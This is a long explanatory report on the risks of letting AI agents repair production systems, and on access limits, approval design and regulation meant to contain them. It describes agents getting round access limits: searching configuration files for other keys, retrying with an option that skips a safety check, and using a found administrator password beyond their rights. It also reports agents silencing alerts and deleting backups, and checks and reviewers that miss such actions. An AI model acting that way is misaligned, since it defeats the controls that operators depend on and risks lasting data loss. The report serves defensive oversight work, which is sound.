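*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares AI agents with human database administrators on 106 faults set up in running PostgreSQL databases. The administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults (about 99), while the best automated system safely repaired 17.9% (about 19). Across all 848 automated runs, 19.6% achieved the required recovery, but only 12.4% did so safely. This suggests that more than a third of the successful repairs broke a safety constraint.

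Each system had one attempt per fault. The agents also used older models than the best ones in Incident-Arena, so the gap has probably narrowed since, but it would have to narrow a great deal to undermine the case for having a person decide. People make the same kinds of mistake. An engineer caused GitLab's loss of its production database in 2017, on which Ji and colleagues based their data-deletion tasks. The risk of human error is a good reason to require a second person for such changes, but it hardly justifies letting an agent make them alone.

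### A right diagnosis and a wrong action

Letting an agent act may be unsafe even when it has correctly diagnosed the fault. Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, tested this with R2Act, a set of 302 incidents in a demonstration shop, each with a list of valid repairs. Five language models that could look up similar cases named the faulty service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents, but proposed a valid repair in only 36.8% to 60.3%. Even when a model identified both the service and the type of fault correctly, its action was invalid in 39.5% to 62.0% of cases.

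For example, one fault stopped the shopping cart service from looking up network addresses. Restarting the service is an obvious response, but it leaves the faulty lookup in place. A service that runs out of memory may need a higher memory limit, but the model might restart it instead, as the engineer did in this reference's first example.

The results depend heavily on the address faults, which make up 96 of the 302 incidents. None of the five models produced a valid plan for any of them, often because the plan left out a required detail about what to repair. Without those 96, the share of valid repairs would be about 54% to 88%. R2Act also doesn't distinguish invalid actions that waste a few minutes from those that make the outage worse. It uses a single small application, where an agent has less to break than it would at most companies.

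Qi and colleagues also tried a fixed rule that chose an action from the type of fault alone. Given the correct diagnosis, the rule chose the right action 59.9% of the time. The best language model did so in 60.5% of the incidents it had diagnosed correctly. In this test, the model was barely more accurate than a short table that engineers could have written and checked beforehand.

### Eight changes to rule out

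Together, the tests support the Five Eyes agencies' advice that people, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. An agent may pick the wrong target, takes little account of the stakes, and may treat an unfinished task as complete. It should be forbidden to make the eight changes below, either because a mistake could do severe damage before anyone could stop or reverse it, or because the change removes a safeguard that limits other mistakes.

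| Change | Why a person must decide | What the model may prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting data or backups | Nobody can restore data that has no surviving copy | A list of what would go and which copies would remain |
| Changing a database schema | A rollback of the software doesn't bring back a deleted column | The change itself, and a list of programs that use the affected tables |
| Changing access rights or credentials | Every other limit depends on them | A list of who would gain or lose access |
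| Switching off monitoring or security | It hides later mistakes and attacks | Evidence that an alert is faulty, and a corrected rule |
| Changing network-wide routing | It can cut off users, and the engineers who would reverse it, within seconds | A comparison of routes before and after |
| Moving traffic to another region | It can overload the healthy region and lose recent data | Figures for spare capacity and copying delay |
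| Changing all servers at once | It leaves no healthy servers to fall back on | A plan in stages, with a stop condition for each |
| Overriding a change freeze | The reason for the freeze may not be in any system the model can read | A request for an exception |

The agent should have no credentials that would let it make any of these eight changes, since the PocketOS and Replit incidents both show that an instruction alone gives little protection. The list should also describe effects rather than commands, because a rule against `DELETE` doesn't cover a request to remove a storage volume, an instruction to "recreate" an environment, or a shorter retention period that erases old records overnight.

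**Data and backups.** Backups are at particular risk because they look unused. Kaya and colleagues gave small language models everyday tasks in nine database systems. With default settings, the share of trials with a permanent loss of protected data ranged from zero on Apache Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table, to 15% on MySQL and SQLite. The test had cleared a log that might have helped a real MySQL server recover. In 215 of the 392 trials with a loss, the only thing lost was a backup copy of the orders table. One task had told the agent to remove everything the application didn't use, and applications don't use their backups in normal operation.

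Kaya and colleagues also saw commands meant for staging destroy production data. On a system called Valkey, every connection starts in database 0, where the test kept its production data. In 23 trials, an agent emptied production instead of staging because it hadn't switched databases first. Letting an agent delete freely in a test environment is therefore reasonable only if it can't reach production from there.

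**Schema changes.** A schema defines a database's tables and columns. Several programs, and often two versions of the same program, depend on it at the same time. Suppose an agent renames the column `amount` to `total` because the new version of the payment service uses that name. Servers still running the old version fail immediately. If an engineer then rolls back the release to stop the errors, every server will run the old version and fail. Google's outage in March 2022, described earlier, had a similar cause. Adding an optional column is much safer than renaming or removing one, but it can still block other work on a busy table, so a person should choose when to do it.

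**Access rights and credentials.** An agent that can widen its own access can give itself permission to make every other change on the list, so the other bans depend on this one. The ban should cover using credentials as well as creating them. Kaya and colleagues left an administrator's password in a database table where agents with limited rights might find it. One small model saw the password in 70 trials and used it in 20, mostly to make a schema change that its own account couldn't. Across the whole test, agents used the password in only 24 of 4,032 trials, but in the PocketOS case, finding a token once was enough to cause harm. An agent that lacks permission for a step should stop and report this to a person.

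Reducing access can also cause an outage. If an agent replaces a database password and a service still uses the old one, that service fails. If it revokes the wrong administrator's rights, the person who could correct the mistake may be unable to log in.

**Monitoring and security.** An agent told to clear an alert can silence it instead of repairing the service, and a check that looks only at the alert will count either as a success. If the agent silences the alert, nobody gets paged for the original fault or for whatever the agent breaks next. Similarly, switching off a security tool may make a service faster, because these tools use memory, block traffic and force restarts. It may also let an attack go undetected, perhaps months later, which no measurement taken during the incident would show.

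**Network-wide routing.** A routing rule tells traffic which path to take. A mistake in one service's rule affects that service, but a mistake in a network-wide rule can disconnect everything within seconds, possibly including the monitoring system, the chat tool and the engineers' own remote access. Engineers may then be unable to reach the machine to roll the change back, even if the rollback takes only one command. Before such a change, a person should confirm that there is a separate way to reach the machine.

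**Regional failover** sends the traffic of a failing region to a healthy one. Large services often run in two or more regions, which are groups of data centres far enough apart that one disaster won't affect more than one of them. If two regions each use 60% of their capacity, failover leaves the healthy one needing 120% of its capacity, before counting customers' retries. The healthy region may also lack the latest data. If copying between regions runs 30 seconds behind and the company takes 20 orders a second, 600 orders are missing after the switch. Customers then place new orders in the second region, and someone has to merge the two sets of records later.

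The ban on regional failovers is the most debatable, because a failover can also end an outage quickly. Suppose an outage costs $5,000 a minute, waiting for an engineer adds ten minutes, and an unnecessary or failed switch costs $1 million. The wait then costs $50,000, so an agent would save money on average only if its error rate were less than five percentage points above the engineer's (0.05 × $1 million = $50,000). UnderSpecBench, Incident-Arena and R2Act include no regional failovers, so they don't test whether an agent meets that standard. Until a team has evidence from its own rehearsals, the agent should collect the figures on capacity and replication lag while the engineer gets to a keyboard.

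**Fleet-wide rollout.** In the payment outage, all three servers loaded the new connection limit at 14:02. If one had loaded it first, the other two would have kept taking payments, and comparing them with the first would have pointed to the cause. A limit meant to prevent fleet-wide changes has to count all the servers an agent has changed within a period, including any that another agent changed for the same reason. If it only restricts the size of each action, an agent that restarts one server every second can restart 600 in ten minutes.

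**Change freezes.** Companies often forbid changes before a busy sales day, during an audit or while key staff are away. An agent may detect a fault and find a fix that looks safe, but the data available to it may not show that the only engineer who understands the billing system is on a plane. If the agent could grant exceptions for its own fixes, the freeze would block only the changes it would have rejected anyway. Ending a serious outage during a freeze may require a change to production. Someone who knows why the company declared the freeze and has the authority to lift it should make that change.

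## Access limits and human approval that hold in practice

A ban on deleting backups works only if something other than the model enforces it. Many teams write such bans into the prompt, for example "never touch production", where the model processes them as text alongside the task and the contents of any logs. The instruction makes a forbidden action less likely, but the action still succeeds if the agent's credentials allow it.

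Even a small failure rate adds up. Suppose an agent follows an instruction 999 times out of 1,000 when it has some reason to break it. Over 1,000 such occasions, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. An access key without delete permission would prevent the agent from using it to delete anything on all 1,000 occasions.

Agents may try to get around access limits during ordinary work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's incident log, none of which involved an attacker. One agent hit an authentication error and searched configuration files for other keys, much as the PocketOS agent found its token. Another saw a deployment fail a safety check and retried with an option that skips the check. A third, told "cancel my job", tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The Australian Signals Directorate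 and its partners also warn that agents may bypass system-level instructions to reach their objectives.

Instructions are still worth writing, because an agent that has been told its limits wastes fewer calls on actions that will fail.

### Ten limits, in order

1. Give the agent its own identity. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that Google's agents must not use the standing credentials of their developers, since a single bad prompt could then bring down global infrastructure. With a separate account, the record also shows which changes came from the agent, and staff can disable it without locking out a colleague.
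2. Issue credentials for one task and let them expire. An alert on the payment service might give the agent a key that works on that service for 30 minutes. The program around the model should hold the key, so that it never enters the model's input. Expiry limits what someone can do with a leaked key tomorrow. It doesn't prevent a mistake in the first few seconds, so the key also has to be narrow.
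3. Make access read-only by default. The team then adds each permission to change something separately, for a stated reason.
4. Don't provide a general shell, a command line that can run any program. A list of banned commands doesn't make a shell safe, because the agent can write a script that assembles the banned command. If the work needs a shell, Ji and colleagues suggest having the operating system intercept destructive operations and block them or ask for confirmation.
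5. Provide a fixed list of typed tools, which accept only certain kinds of input. A restart tool might accept `pay-1`, `pay-2` or `pay-3` and reject everything else, including "all". One tool should let the agent ask a person a question. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, the same model asked for clarification in 31.8% of runs with one agent program and 10.5% with another, perhaps because only the first offered a tool for asking.
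6. Require a dry run before every change. Google demands this of any system that its agents use. The tool can enforce the rule by giving each dry run a number and refusing a real change without a matching one. The number should stop working if the system has changed in the meantime.
7. Limit the rate of calls and changes, and add a circuit breaker, an automatic cut-off for an agent that repeats itself or keeps failing. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, stops and turns to the user after its automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.
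8. Put a stop switch outside the agent. It should revoke the agent's credentials as well as end its program, because other copies may still be running. The team also has to decide what a safe stop is. An agent halted halfway through a configuration change on three servers leaves two versions running.
9. Keep backups where the agent can't reach them, in a separate account whose credentials the agent never holds. A minimum retention period, which nobody can shorten, protects the copies even if that account's key leaks.
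10. Keep a full record of who started the task, what the agent read, each call and its result, each dry run and each approval. The tools should write the record, and the agent should have no way to edit it. Google's agents also log their hypotheses, reasons and confidence. That helps a reviewer, but the model wrote it, so the list of calls is better evidence of what happened.

A small team may not manage all ten at once. The separate identity, read-only access and backups the AI cannot reach should come first, since they limit the damage even if the others fail.

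Fixed permissions also don't account for timing. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give the example of draining a cell (taking a group of servers out of the pool that receives traffic), which may be low-risk on a normal afternoon but high-risk during a regional peak. Google therefore assesses each proposed action against current deployments, active incidents and the time of day. Similarly, a system should check the agent's permissions on every call rather than once at start-up, so that the agent can't keep using a permission after someone has withdrawn it.

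### A permission list and its tests

Suppose a company wants an assistant that reads the payment service's logs and opens tickets. Any other action the assistant attempts should fail.

| Tool | Accepted input | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| `search_logs` | `payments`, `checkout` or `queue`; a time range; a phrase | 60 minutes of logs and 500 lines per call; 30 calls in ten minutes |
| `read_metric` | One of 40 named measurements; a time range | 30 calls in ten minutes |
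| `open_ticket` | A title, text and links to log lines | Payments team's queue only; preview first; five an hour |
| `add_comment` | Text, and the number of a ticket the assistant opened | 20 an hour |
| `ask_engineer` | A question | Three an hour |

The ticket tool has no input for severity or recipients, so the assistant can't accidentally page anyone through an older script that reads those fields. The assistant can still copy an attacker's text from a log into a ticket, so ordinary code should label each ticket to warn people and other programs that a model wrote the ticket from untrusted text.

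The team then has to test that forbidden actions fail, without going through the model. If an engineer asks the assistant to delete a storage volume and it declines, she learns only that the model declined once. To test the access limit, she needs to send the request herself, using the assistant's key. The target should be a dummy volume, because the deletion will go ahead if the limit is missing.

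| Attempt with the assistant's key | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Delete an empty volume made for the test | Permission denied; the volume is still there |
| Restart a spare server that has production's access rules | Permission denied |
| Read the payroll system's logs | Permission denied |
| Grant the assistant another permission | Permission denied |
| Edit the record of its calls | Permission denied |
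| List or delete backups | Permission denied |
| Run a shell command | No such tool |
| Send data to an outside address | Connection blocked |
| Open a sixth ticket within an hour | Refused by the rate limit |
| Search logs after the key has expired | Key rejected |
| Search logs after someone has used the stop switch | Key rejected |

All eleven attempts would also fail if the key didn't work at all, so the engineer has to confirm that the five permitted tools still work. She should also read the error messages, because "Volume not found" means she mistyped the name and the attempt didn't test the key's permissions. The team should repeat the tests on a regular schedule and after every change to access rights, because colleagues tend to add permissions for good reasons and forget to remove them.

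Despite the tests, the assistant could still come across a more powerful key belonging to someone else. One precaution is to leave a fake administrator key where the assistant can read it, with an alarm that goes off if anyone tries to use it.

### What an approval needs

An "approve" button alone is not enough to safeguard production when an agent proposes changes. In the payment outage, Ana's agent might send this request to restore the connection limit on one server.

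| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Exact command | `set-limit payments 200 --server pay-1` |
| Target | pay-1, production; no other server |
| Dry run at 14:17 | The limit on pay-1 rises from 20 to 200; the three servers' combined maximum rises from 60 connections to 240 |
| Evidence | Three log lines showing the cut at 14:02; graph of normal query times |
| Rollback | `set-limit payments 20 --server pay-1` |
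| Approver | Chen, database team; after five minutes, the team's second engineer |
| If nobody answers | Refused at 14:27, and the system pages the incident manager |

Ordinary code should fill in the command, target and dry-run result in the approval request, because the model's description of its own command may be wrong. A persuasive explanation can also mislead a reviewer. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its automated check, a second model that decides whether an action may go ahead. When Anthropic included them along with the results of earlier calls, the check did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what the user asked for. A human approver does need the evidence, but should see the exact command first.

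Each approval should cover a single run of one exact command. If the agent changes the command at all, or someone else alters the limit before it runs, the system should ask again. A general remark in the chat, such as "yes, fix it", shouldn't count as approval. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined from its own check, the check had detected the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. In one case, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), which doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history.

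Chen is a good approver because he can find out whether the lower limit was deliberate, but he needs a few free minutes to do so. If he is already handling another outage, the request should go to someone else.

The system has to treat an unanswered approval request as a refusal. If it ran the command after ten minutes without an answer, an engineer who slept through the page would have approved it. After a refusal, customers still can't pay, so the system should start calling a second person well before the deadline.

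### What a 93% approval rate shows

Claude Code originally asked users before running a command or changing a file, and Anthropic found that they approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later figure of 97%. It says this figure suggests that many users click through by reflex, but that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

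An approval rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers catch dangerous requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of them dangerous. A perfect reviewer would refuse those 20 and approve 98%. Another reviewer might refuse 70 harmless requests as a matter of taste and approve all 20 dangerous ones, for an approval rate of 93%. At that rate, most requests interrupt people without changing what happens, which makes inattention likely. The 93% figure comes from programming, so it may not match the rate for production changes.

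Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is much better evidence. Partway through each coding session, the experiment replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but part of the drop may be because testers who click quickly are more likely to get through that many prompts.

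The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers, who read very little, caught only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 (89.6%).

But the testers had nothing of their own at stake, and an engineer who will have to answer for a failed payment system probably reads more carefully. The commands were also chosen to be clearly dangerous, which made them easier for the check to catch. In Anthropic's earlier test, the check missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic, which sells the product, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

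### Fewer approvals, with more in each

If an agent asks for approval at every step, the important request comes late in a long series. Suppose it makes 57 harmless queries during an outage and then proposes three changes, one of them dangerous. If the engineer has to approve all 60 steps, she sees the dangerous one after more than 50 prompts, and Anthropic's testers caught about 5% of dangerous requests that late. If the queries need no approval, she sees it among the first three prompts, where the testers caught about 17%. That would still let about five out of six dangerous changes through, so the access limits have to keep any wrongly approved change small and reversible.

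A request with more content may get a more careful reading. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of single requests. They may have rejected plans because they preferred another approach, so this doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step. A plan also leaves out the exact commands. Bundling 30 commands into one approval could hide a harmful one as well as a long series of prompts does. A reasonable compromise is to require one approval for each change that has its own rollback.

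Requiring approval for every action also leads people to turn the approval prompts off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered a whole language such as Python, which in practice permits any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. In an operations team, one engineer with such settings could remove a control that everyone else relies on, so only an administrator should be able to change them.

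A team can test its approvers much as Anthropic did, by occasionally sending them a dangerous request that does nothing if approved. Approvers should know that drills happen, but not when to expect them. The team should run drills in quiet periods, because a fake request during a real outage would distract approvers from the outage. If they catch only four out of 20, the team should shorten the queue or improve the requests before letting the agent propose more actions.

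### Change management under DORA

DORA, the source of the reporting deadlines for financial firms described earlier, also sets duties for changes to their systems. It has applied since 17 January 2025, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs notes. The table combines the text of the act with the more detailed technical standards the European Union adopted under it.

| Duty | Where | What it means for an agent |
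|---|---|---|
| Record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify every change | DORA, Article 9 | Its changes go through the same process as a person's |
| Keep those who approve changes independent of those who request and implement them | Standards, Article 17 | Neither the agent nor the team using it approves its changes |
| Identify ways to abort a change or recover from it | Standards, Article 17 | Every request includes a rollback |
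| Have safeguards for emergency changes, and assess and approve them afterwards | Standards, Article 17 | The record must be good enough for a later review |
| Identify every person and system, and limit shared accounts | Standards, Articles 20 and 21 | It has its own identity |
| Grant the least access needed, and update access rights for critical functions at least every six months | Standards, Article 21 | Someone reviews its permission list on that schedule |
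| Restore backups on systems separate from the original | DORA, Article 12 | Its key doesn't work on the systems used for recovery |

The independence rule is easy to break with an agent. If Ana tells the agent to fix the payment service and then approves its command, she has both requested and approved the change. In a bank, approval by Chen from the database team would be closer to what Article 17 requires. Independent reviewers can still be inattentive. If two of them each missed 86.4% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, both would miss about 75% of them (0.864²).

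An independent approver may not be awake at two in the morning. The emergency procedure lets a firm act first and approve afterwards if it has adequate safeguards. Firms would be unwise to treat this as general permission for agents, because approval the next day can't restore deleted data.

None of these articles mentions AI agents. Article 17 also doesn't specify whether one approval can cover a whole class of routine changes in advance, so a firm that wants this should ask its supervisor. *ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, from Malta's financial supervisor, the MFSA, lists AI among the new technologies whose risks firms should assess when they change their systems. The MFSA also expects changes to be approved before they go live and to have a tested rollback. Some smaller firms, including certain investment firms and payment institutions, follow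 a simplified version of DORA.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, but these requirements don't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the maker must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, monitor it, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness probably won't prevent that if the system sends them 60 requests an hour.

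Few operations tools are likely to fall under these duties. The act classes AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, such as cloud services and data centres, as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret this narrowly. The system must directly protect the infrastructure from physical damage, or people from physical harm, and a member state must have designated the operator as a critical entity. The guidelines include a fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre, but exclude AI for managing trouble tickets, optimising a network or predicting its load, as well as AI used solely for cybersecurity.

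The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act this summer, likewise explains in its introduction that a system intended solely for automation, service efficiency or performance optimisation has no safety function. By this reading, an agent that can delete every customer's records isn't high-risk under this heading, because lost data is not physical harm. So a company can't conclude that an operations agent is safe just because the Act doesn't class it as high-risk here. That classification changes if the provider intends the agent to supervise a system with a safety function, such as the fire alarm controller, because the draft guidelines count such supervision as a safety function.

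The same regulation postponed the duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems on the high-risk list, which includes critical infrastructure. For AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in use before December 2027 stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. Those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

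The guidelines could still change. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July 2026 and that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year. A data centre operator whose AI has any connection to fire, power or cooling controls should check the final version before relying on the draft.

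## When a narrow automatic action can be allowed

Waiting for a person to approve a change makes an outage longer. Suppose an outage costs a company $500 a minute, and the on-call engineer needs six minutes to wake up, read the agent's request and approve it. The wait costs $3,000, even if the request is for a routine restart she has always approved. A pre-approved automatic action avoids this cost.

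The case for allowing some automatic actions gets stronger as the number of changes grows. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that companies using AI to write software are aiming for up to four times as many changes. If 1% of changes cause a minor incident, a team that goes from 1,000 changes a month to 4,000 will have 40 such incidents instead of 10. Google wants to support this growth without spending more on operations, so it plans to have agents handle routine incidents, such as a local shortage of capacity. The fourfold increase is still only a target, and better testing could keep the number of incidents down. But few companies will hire four times as many on-call engineers, and people who approve many similar requests in a row tend to stop reading them.

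Neither argument is a strong reason to automate the eight changes ruled out earlier, because saving a few minutes rarely makes up for an irreversible mistake.

### AI Operator and its gateway

Google's AI Operator already acts alone on minor incidents but needs approval for critical operations. In both cases, it has to send its request to a separate gateway called Actus. For example, it would have to go through Actus to drain a group of servers so that they stop receiving traffic.

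1. Plan. The gateway gives AI Operator a filtered list of tools, such as draining traffic or adding capacity. AI Operator picks one, and the gateway fills in the missing details to produce an exact plan.
2. Safety checks. The gateway performs a dry run, confirms that the action relates to an open incident, and looks for other actions in progress at the same time. For a drain, it also checks that the remaining servers have enough spare capacity and that the drain stays within a global rate limit.
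3. Downgrade to human approval. If the risk score is high or production looks abnormal, the gateway holds the request and asks an engineer to approve it, even if AI Operator could normally drain these servers alone.
4. Check of the result. The gateway keeps querying the servers until it knows whether the drain succeeded. AI Operator separately waits to see whether the alert clears.
5. Emergency stop. Engineers have a "Red Button" that can pause all agent actions in progress, block new ones, or revoke every agent's permission to act without approval.

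These checks test whether an action is safe to run, not whether it will help. In the payment outage, a request to restart pay-2 would probably have passed them all, because there was an open incident and a dry run would have shown nothing unusual. The restart wouldn't have fixed anything, since pay-2 would have loaded the same low connection limit again, but it would have wasted only a few minutes. A gateway like this limits the harm from a wrong diagnosis but doesn't make one less likely, so the agent still needs a good record of choosing the right action.

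Google lets an agent act without approval only in specific situations, after sustained success in tests on past incidents for which experts have verified the right mitigation. The agent gets no credit for answering "roll back" if the right mitigation was to return a particular program to a particular version. However, an agent can match what engineers did without choosing an action that would restore the service. If a service recovered for another reason just after a restart, and the expert reviewer missed the coincidence, the test would reward the agent for recommending the restart.

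Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI Operator has run in thousands of incidents. They don't say what share it resolved, what share it handled without approval, how often engineers rejected its suggestions, or how often its actions made matters worse. They also don't define a minor incident. They show one failure, in which AI Operator misdiagnosed the fault. Another model then criticised its reasoning and filed a bug with an improvement plan. Google measured outcomes for Incident Hypothesis in an A/B test, but it hasn't published a comparable result for AI Operator.

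### Evidence on agents that act

Zhao and colleagues audited 22 language-model systems for their survey. AI Operator isn't among them, but the evidence on those systems has a similar gap. Fourteen only give advice, six investigate without being able to change anything, and two act without asking each time. None was evaluated at the level between those last two, where the agent prepares a change and a person approves it. The audit counts what each system did in its evaluation, not what its designers believe it could do, and also grades the evidence.

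| Grade | Evidence | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A design or proposal | At most, that the design is feasible |
| E1 | A benchmark, including faults planted in a test system | How accurate the system is compared with others |
| E2 | Past production incidents, replayed offline | How it handles a realistic mix of incidents, though with hindsight |
| E3 | A deployment, a trial on live incidents without power to act, or a user study | That people use it |
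| E4 | A controlled comparison in production that measures recovery and harm | That outcomes improved |

Twelve of the 22 have E3 evidence, mostly for advice or investigation. Neither of the two that act has E4 evidence. Zhao and colleagues point out that an experiment with real actions exposes production to the errors it is meant to measure, which makes such evidence hard to collect. AI Operator would get an E3 based on what Google has published. Companies may have better unpublished evidence.

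One of the two systems that act is *Nissist*, the Microsoft system that follows troubleshooting guides. It breaks each guide into units, each with a purpose, an action, and links from the possible results to the next unit. If its software supports the action, Nissist runs it and uses the result to choose the next unit. Otherwise, it gives the step to the engineer. In a study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents, it mitigated 77% of simple incidents and 53% of hard ones without human help, and cut the time to mitigate by 99% and 95%, respectively, compared with working by hand.

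These results are hard to interpret. As described, the study should have had about 50 attempts with Nissist, but the exact figure for simple incidents, 77.19%, is only possible with at least 57. In the worked example, Nissist runs a query, which changes nothing, so it isn't clear how many of the automatic steps in the study altered a live system. There are also no figures for harmful actions or rollbacks, which a team would most need before letting Nissist act alone.

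STRATUS, the other system, lets an agent try repairs but undoes any that make things worse. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, define the severity of a fault as a weighted sum:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service targets + w₃ × unhealthy machines

A complete crash counts as infinitely severe. Before each repair, the agent records the state of the system. It then runs up to 20 commands. If the severity is higher afterwards than before, an undo agent restores the recorded state. Otherwise, the changes stay. The severity after any completed attempt therefore can't exceed the severity at the start of the incident.

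This guarantee assumes that only one agent makes changes at a time, that each attempt has a limited number of commands, and that an undo restores the earlier state exactly. The last assumption is the hardest to meet. STRATUS blocks commands it can't reverse, and moves files to backup storage instead of deleting them. But Chen and colleagues concede that undo remains difficult for programs that keep their own state or deal with outside systems. An undo can't recall a confirmation email, for example. In a real outage, engineers would probably be making changes too, and restoring the earlier state could erase their work.

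The guarantee also does not cover what happens during an attempt. In one example, installing a faulty version raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before the undo returns it to 15. The other agents never see this intermediate state, but customers are affected by it. A repair that silenced an alert without fixing anything would lower the severity score, unless another rule prevented it.

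Running on GPT-4o, now an old model, STRATUS repaired nine of 13 faults in one benchmark and nine of 18 in another. It repaired nine of the 13 when it could undo failed attempts before retrying, but only three when it retried without undoing them and two when it had a single attempt. In eight cases from the other benchmark, it succeeded by restarting programs one by one, which worked only because the planted faults didn't survive a restart. Restarting wouldn't fix a wrong setting in a real configuration file. STRATUS was also slow, averaging about 14 minutes per problem in the first benchmark and 29 in the second.

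### Narya, an older exception

The best evidence for automatic action comes from a system without a language model. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya, which Microsoft built for its Azure cloud. Each physical machine in Azure runs several virtual machines, which are simulated computers that customers rent. Narya predicts which physical machines will fail soon and chooses a response from a fixed list. It might move the virtual machines off a failing machine, stop placing new ones on it, or do nothing. Narya has rate limits, a cap on how many machines each rule can take out of use in one cluster, and a ban on certain responses to certain faults.

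Narya assigned the machines it flagged to different responses at random, and the team compared how many interruptions customers had. In March 2020, Narya reduced interruptions from the hardware faults it covered by 26% compared with the previous fixed policy. Always choosing the best response would have reduced them by 35%. Narya's successor has run since 2024 and has cut reboots by over 36% more, according to Microsoft's *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*.

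About one in five of Narya's predictions were wrong, but the system was still useful, partly because moving a virtual machine unnecessarily usually causes only a brief pause. A similar error rate would be unacceptable for an agent that deletes databases.

Engineers expected a soft reboot to help with one kind of disk error, and a few offline tests had gone well. A soft reboot reloads the machine's operating system while preserving the virtual machines. When Narya tried it in production experiments on 51 machines, it failed on all of them because they didn't meet the conditions for it. Narya's results don't show that a language model would choose actions well, but they do show the value of keeping the list of possible actions short enough for a team to measure each one.

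### Earning one automatic action

Zhao and colleagues recommend starting with an action that is frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically. They expect agents to gain authority through many narrow permissions rather than one broad one. Restarting a single stuck payment server is a good candidate. The company has three such servers, so it might let the agent restart one at a time, with at most one restart an hour, and only while the three are using less than 60% of their capacity on average. The other two would then average less than 90% of theirs during the restart.

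The team should first ask whether this task needs a language model. If a few fixed checks can recognise a stuck server, an ordinary program can restart it more cheaply and predictably. A model is useful only if the evidence needs interpreting, for instance to tell a stuck server from one that is slowly finishing a large job.

If the job does need a model, the agent can earn the permission in four stages.

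1. Replay. The team gives the agent records of past incidents, cut off at the point where an engineer had to decide. Some should involve faults that a restart wouldn't fix, and some should involve no fault at all, so that doing nothing is sometimes the right answer. Replay can't harm customers, but it also can't show what a different action would have done.
2. Shadow mode. The agent investigates live alerts and records what it would do, but has no credentials to do it. Engineers see this record only after making their own decision. Shadow mode shows whether the agent can decide in time when some of the data is late or missing.
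3. Approved actions. A person authorises each restart. The team checks the result after a few minutes and again the next day, because some damage takes time to appear.
4. One automatic action. The agent restarts a server within the limits and informs the on-call engineer. If the server isn't healthy within five minutes, the agent pages her instead of trying something else.

In the third stage, the actions engineers refuse matter as much as the results of those they approve. Suppose engineers approve 300 restarts, all harmless, and refuse 12. An agent acting alone would have carried out all 312. Unless the team can show that the 12 would also have been harmless, the record reflects the engineers' judgement as well as the agent's.

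In the fourth stage, the team can collect E4 evidence by letting the agent act in a random half of eligible incidents and making it wait for approval in the rest. The team should measure harm from when the agent decides to act, not from when the restart begins, so that the comparison includes any harm that occurs during the wait for approval. Levy and colleagues measured from the same point. They also counted interruptions on the machines that received the moved virtual machines, and kept each machine in the same group if it failed repeatedly, because successive faults on one machine are often related.

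The permission should also be easy to withdraw. Zhao and colleagues describe promotion as a reversible decision, not a permanent property of a model. The agent should go back to shadow mode if any of the following happens:

- A restart causes harm, or the agent tries to act outside its limits.
- Engineers start to override or reverse its actions more often.
- The same server needs restarting again and again, which suggests that the restarts are hiding a fault.
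- The model, its tools, the monitoring data or the service changes in a way that could affect the decision.

Such changes are common. In mid-2020, around the time of a major firmware fix, one of Narya's rules began to flag far more machines, including some that were unlikely to fail soon. For another fault, doing nothing looked like the best response for about two months, until moving the virtual machines became consistently better.

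### When automation pays

Suppose the team has seen no bad result in 300 comparable approved restarts. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 good results in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Dividing three by the number of trials gives roughly the same bound. The true rate may be much lower, but the team can't establish that from 300 restarts.

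The table uses this upper bound and the six-minute wait at $500 a minute.

| Cost of a bad restart | Expected loss at a 1% failure rate | Saving from not waiting | Net result per restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $500 | $3,000 | Saves $2,500 |
| $2 million | $20,000 | $3,000 | Loses $17,000 |

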